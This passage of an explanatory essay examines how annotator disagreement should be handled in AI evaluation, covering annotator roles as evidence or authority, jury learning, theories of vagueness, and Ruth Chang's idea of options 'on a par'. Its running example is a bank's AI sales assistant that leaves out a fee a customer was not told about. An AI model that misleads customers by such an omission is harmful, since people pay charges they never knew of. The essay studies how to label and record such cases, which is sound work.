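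They don't think every minority view should be kept. Asking people for their reasons helps a developer decide how much weight to give each label. A label based on a fallacy or no evidence should get less weight, and a conclusion that several people reach through different sound arguments should get more.

Choosing annotators by demographic group isn't enough either. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy, which holds that marginalised people can come to understand their treatment better than outsiders do by reflecting on it and resisting it together, not simply by belonging to a group. The bank would therefore do better to work with debt advisers and consumer organisations than to just add low-income annotators. The weak link between traits and ratings in PluriHarms also suggests that demographic quotas are a poor substitute for asking people what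 they know.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also want annotators who disagree to exchange reasons, since people who expect a challenge look harder for evidence. But discussion makes their judgments less independent, and a lone dissenter may give in to pressure. The bank could record each reader's label and reason both before and after they talk. The argument rests on research into how groups reason, which justifies trying this but doesn't show how much the labels would improve.

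If the bank instead wants to know what its customers think, the readers' disagreement is the result it needs. Training the fifth reader to agree would distort that result.

### Exercising authority

If the readers have authority, their four-to-one vote binds the bank even if its staff find the fifth reader more persuasive. Coyne thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. They would then be a kind of "mini-legislature". The bank's readers meet neither condition, so their vote doesn't bind the bank.

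Majority rule is easier to accept when the losers can expect to win on other issues. Customers who struggle with hidden fees might lose every vote on selling practices, which would give them less reason to accept the majority's decisions.

Coyne classifies Gordon and colleagues' jury learning as an example of authority, because it makes the developer decide explicitly whose views should count. But the developer also picks the jurors, and a model predicts their votes. The jurors don't know that they are serving and can't make binding decisions, so the method represents people's views without giving those people any power.

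Other methods share the legitimacy problem that juries have. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. They argue that none of these methods gives enough justification or political legitimacy to outputs on which people reasonably disagree.

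If nobody has a good claim to decide for everyone, a developer could record where each reader draws the line and let users choose among those lines. One savings customer might want every charge spelled out at once, while another might prefer a short answer with the details later. A game and a school could also treat the same insult differently, so people who lose a vote in one place would not lose everywhere.

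Letting each company choose the line for its own AI assistant works poorly when someone else bears the harm. A bank customer who has never heard of a fee can't ask the assistant to mention it. If each bank chooses for its customers, the bank with the loosest standard for disclosure may sell the most, which gives its competitors a reason to loosen theirs.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute of this kind. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition system to compare members of Congress with arrest photos and reported false matches, 40 per cent of them involving people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a risky use. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that either one side's definition of safety must take priority or both sides must answer to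 a consistent external standard. Leaving the threshold to each Amazon customer would not protect people whom the police wrongly match, because they have no say in it.

A single rule is also risky, because a mistake in it affects everyone. This is a reason to keep common rules to a minimum and let developers be stricter. For example, a regulator could require every seller to disclose fees but let each bank decide how much sales enthusiasm to allow. The omission at turn 3 would then be a breach at any bank, while each bank would set its own limit for turn 5.

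### When a project mixes the roles

Coyne criticises projects that combine incompatible roles for annotators. A developer defeats its own purpose if it asks annotators for the community's standards but drops those who disagree with its staff. Some well-known projects have mixed roles in milder ways. InstructGPT's researchers wanted annotators to follow the researchers' preferences, but also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which better suits annotators whose role is to provide evidence. Anthropic's 2022 project let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but its staff's views could spread through a chat channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne accepts that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

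Vague instructions can accidentally mix the roles. If the bank asks only whether turn 3 is deceptive, one reader may guess at company policy, another may consider how customers would react, and a third may give a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain some of the low agreement in annotation projects. Nobody could confirm that from the labels alone, but the bank could test it by wording the question differently for different groups.

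A company can also misrepresent its annotators' role in public. If the bank says that independent annotators approved its sales methods, but it removed all the annotators who objected to omissions, it appears to share responsibility for a decision it made alone.

Some combinations make sense. If the bank's policy is to follow the best expert opinion, it should recruit experts even though the final standard is its own. Evidence and authority can also coexist. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because it tends to be right and partly because the jurors are ordinary citizens chosen at random.

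Otherwise, Coyne recommends splitting a task into separate questions and settling each in the way that suits it. The contract and the bank's records can show whether the fee existed and whether the customer already knew about it. Asking a sample of customers can show how many would feel misled. A regulator or a representative panel should decide whether the assistant has a duty to volunteer the information, or the bank should decide where it has a legitimate choice. The bank can choose the tone in which the assistant mentions the fee.

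Splitting the questions doesn't settle how much each answer should count. Coyne replies that this is another question to assign to one of the three roles, so someone still has to choose which role gets it.

### Is there a line to find?

Annotators' judgments can be evidence of where the line goes only if there is a fact about where it goes for them to find. In the 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz connect three philosophical theories of vagueness to ways of making AI safe.

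| Theory | What it implies about turn 3 | Related approach to AI | Preferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: a sharp line exists, but people may not know where | The omission is or isn't deception, and some readers are wrong | Learning people's preferences while uncertain about them | People's observed choices |
| Semantic indeterminism: a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it | The readers haven't settled whether "deception" covers omissions | Formal measures of fairness and bias | Whether outcomes are equitable |
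| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favours one definition over another | No further fact could show which reader's definition is right | Value pluralism, which denies that any one scheme can rank all human values | Refusal to accept a system |

The theories and the approaches are only loosely linked. Both versions of the paper quote Mark Zuckerberg's speculation that a mathematical law might govern whom and what people care about, but the 2019 version uses it to illustrate semantic indeterminacy and the 2021 version uses it to illustrate epistemicism. A developer can also learn from people's choices, for example by predicting how those people will vote, without believing in a hidden line.

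The theories are more useful for showing where each approach can fail. Collecting more labels won't locate a line if none exists. A new definition of "deception" won't settle a conflict between candour and brevity. Refusing a system may stop it from doing harm, but Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can produce a fairer alternative.

They propose that people affected by a system should be able to dissent while developers design, train and use it. By dissent they mean feedback that challenges the basis of the system's specification. At turn 3, the fifth reader could contest the bank's definition of deception as well as cast one vote in five. The 2019 version adds that not building the system should remain an option if no agreement emerges at the design stage. A bank that goes ahead also needs a point at which to stop hearing objections and act, and a channel for dissent doesn't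 provide one by itself.

### When neither option is better

Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. People usually assume that if two options are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang argues for a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

Suppose someone can't rank a career in accounting above or below one in skydiving. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the accountant would make accounting better. Yet the person may still find neither better, so the careers weren't equal. Some philosophers instead attribute such cases to vagueness or to ignorance of which option is better.

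Chang believes that current AI systems force a ranking in these cases. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to build systems that recognise hard choices and pass them to people. For instance, a hiring system would flag two candidates as on a par, and a committee would decide which values mattered most. The committee's answer would shape the system's later recommendations. In a 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, she says that committing to an option creates a reason for it that didn't exist before, and that machines can't do this for people.

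At turn 3, the bank might compare listing every fee at once with giving a short answer and the full list at the end. The first is more candid, the second is easier to follow, and the two could be on a par. On Chang's view, an employee who receives this case can commit the bank to candour, and that commitment gives the bank a reason to treat later cases the same way. The employee therefore does more than add a sixth opinion to the five readers' answers.

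But a split vote doesn't show that options are on a par. Each of the five readers may think their own answer is clearly better, and a system that flagged every split would confuse disagreement between people with parity between options. Chang's examples also work best when people choose for themselves, but if the bank commits to brevity, it's the customer who pays the fee.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she means. It also argues that her definition of a hard choice depends on practical reasons, which AI agents don't respond to. The second point seems less damaging, because a system could learn to recognise choices that people find hard without facing them itself. It's an open question whether a system can do this reliably, and the Oxford project lasted one year and used simplified models.

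### Recording the decision

Whoever decides, other people need to know what the final label leaves out. Fazelpour and Fleisher support keeping individual annotators' labels and recording how the developer chose the annotators and how the annotators worked. They add that these records should cover the whole process, because recruiting people with different knowledge achieves little if a later step removes their objections.

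They use disagreement to judge how much confidence a conclusion deserves. If readers split over omissions, for example, a monitor's verdicts on omissions deserve less trust than its verdicts on false denials.

For turn 3, the bank would keep all five labels and the reasons for them. It would also record how it chose the readers, what they knew about the customer, whether they spoke to one another before answering, and who made the final decision. If the bank's managers decided that omissions don't count as deception, the bank should record that decision and shouldn't report that its annotators found no deception at turn 3.
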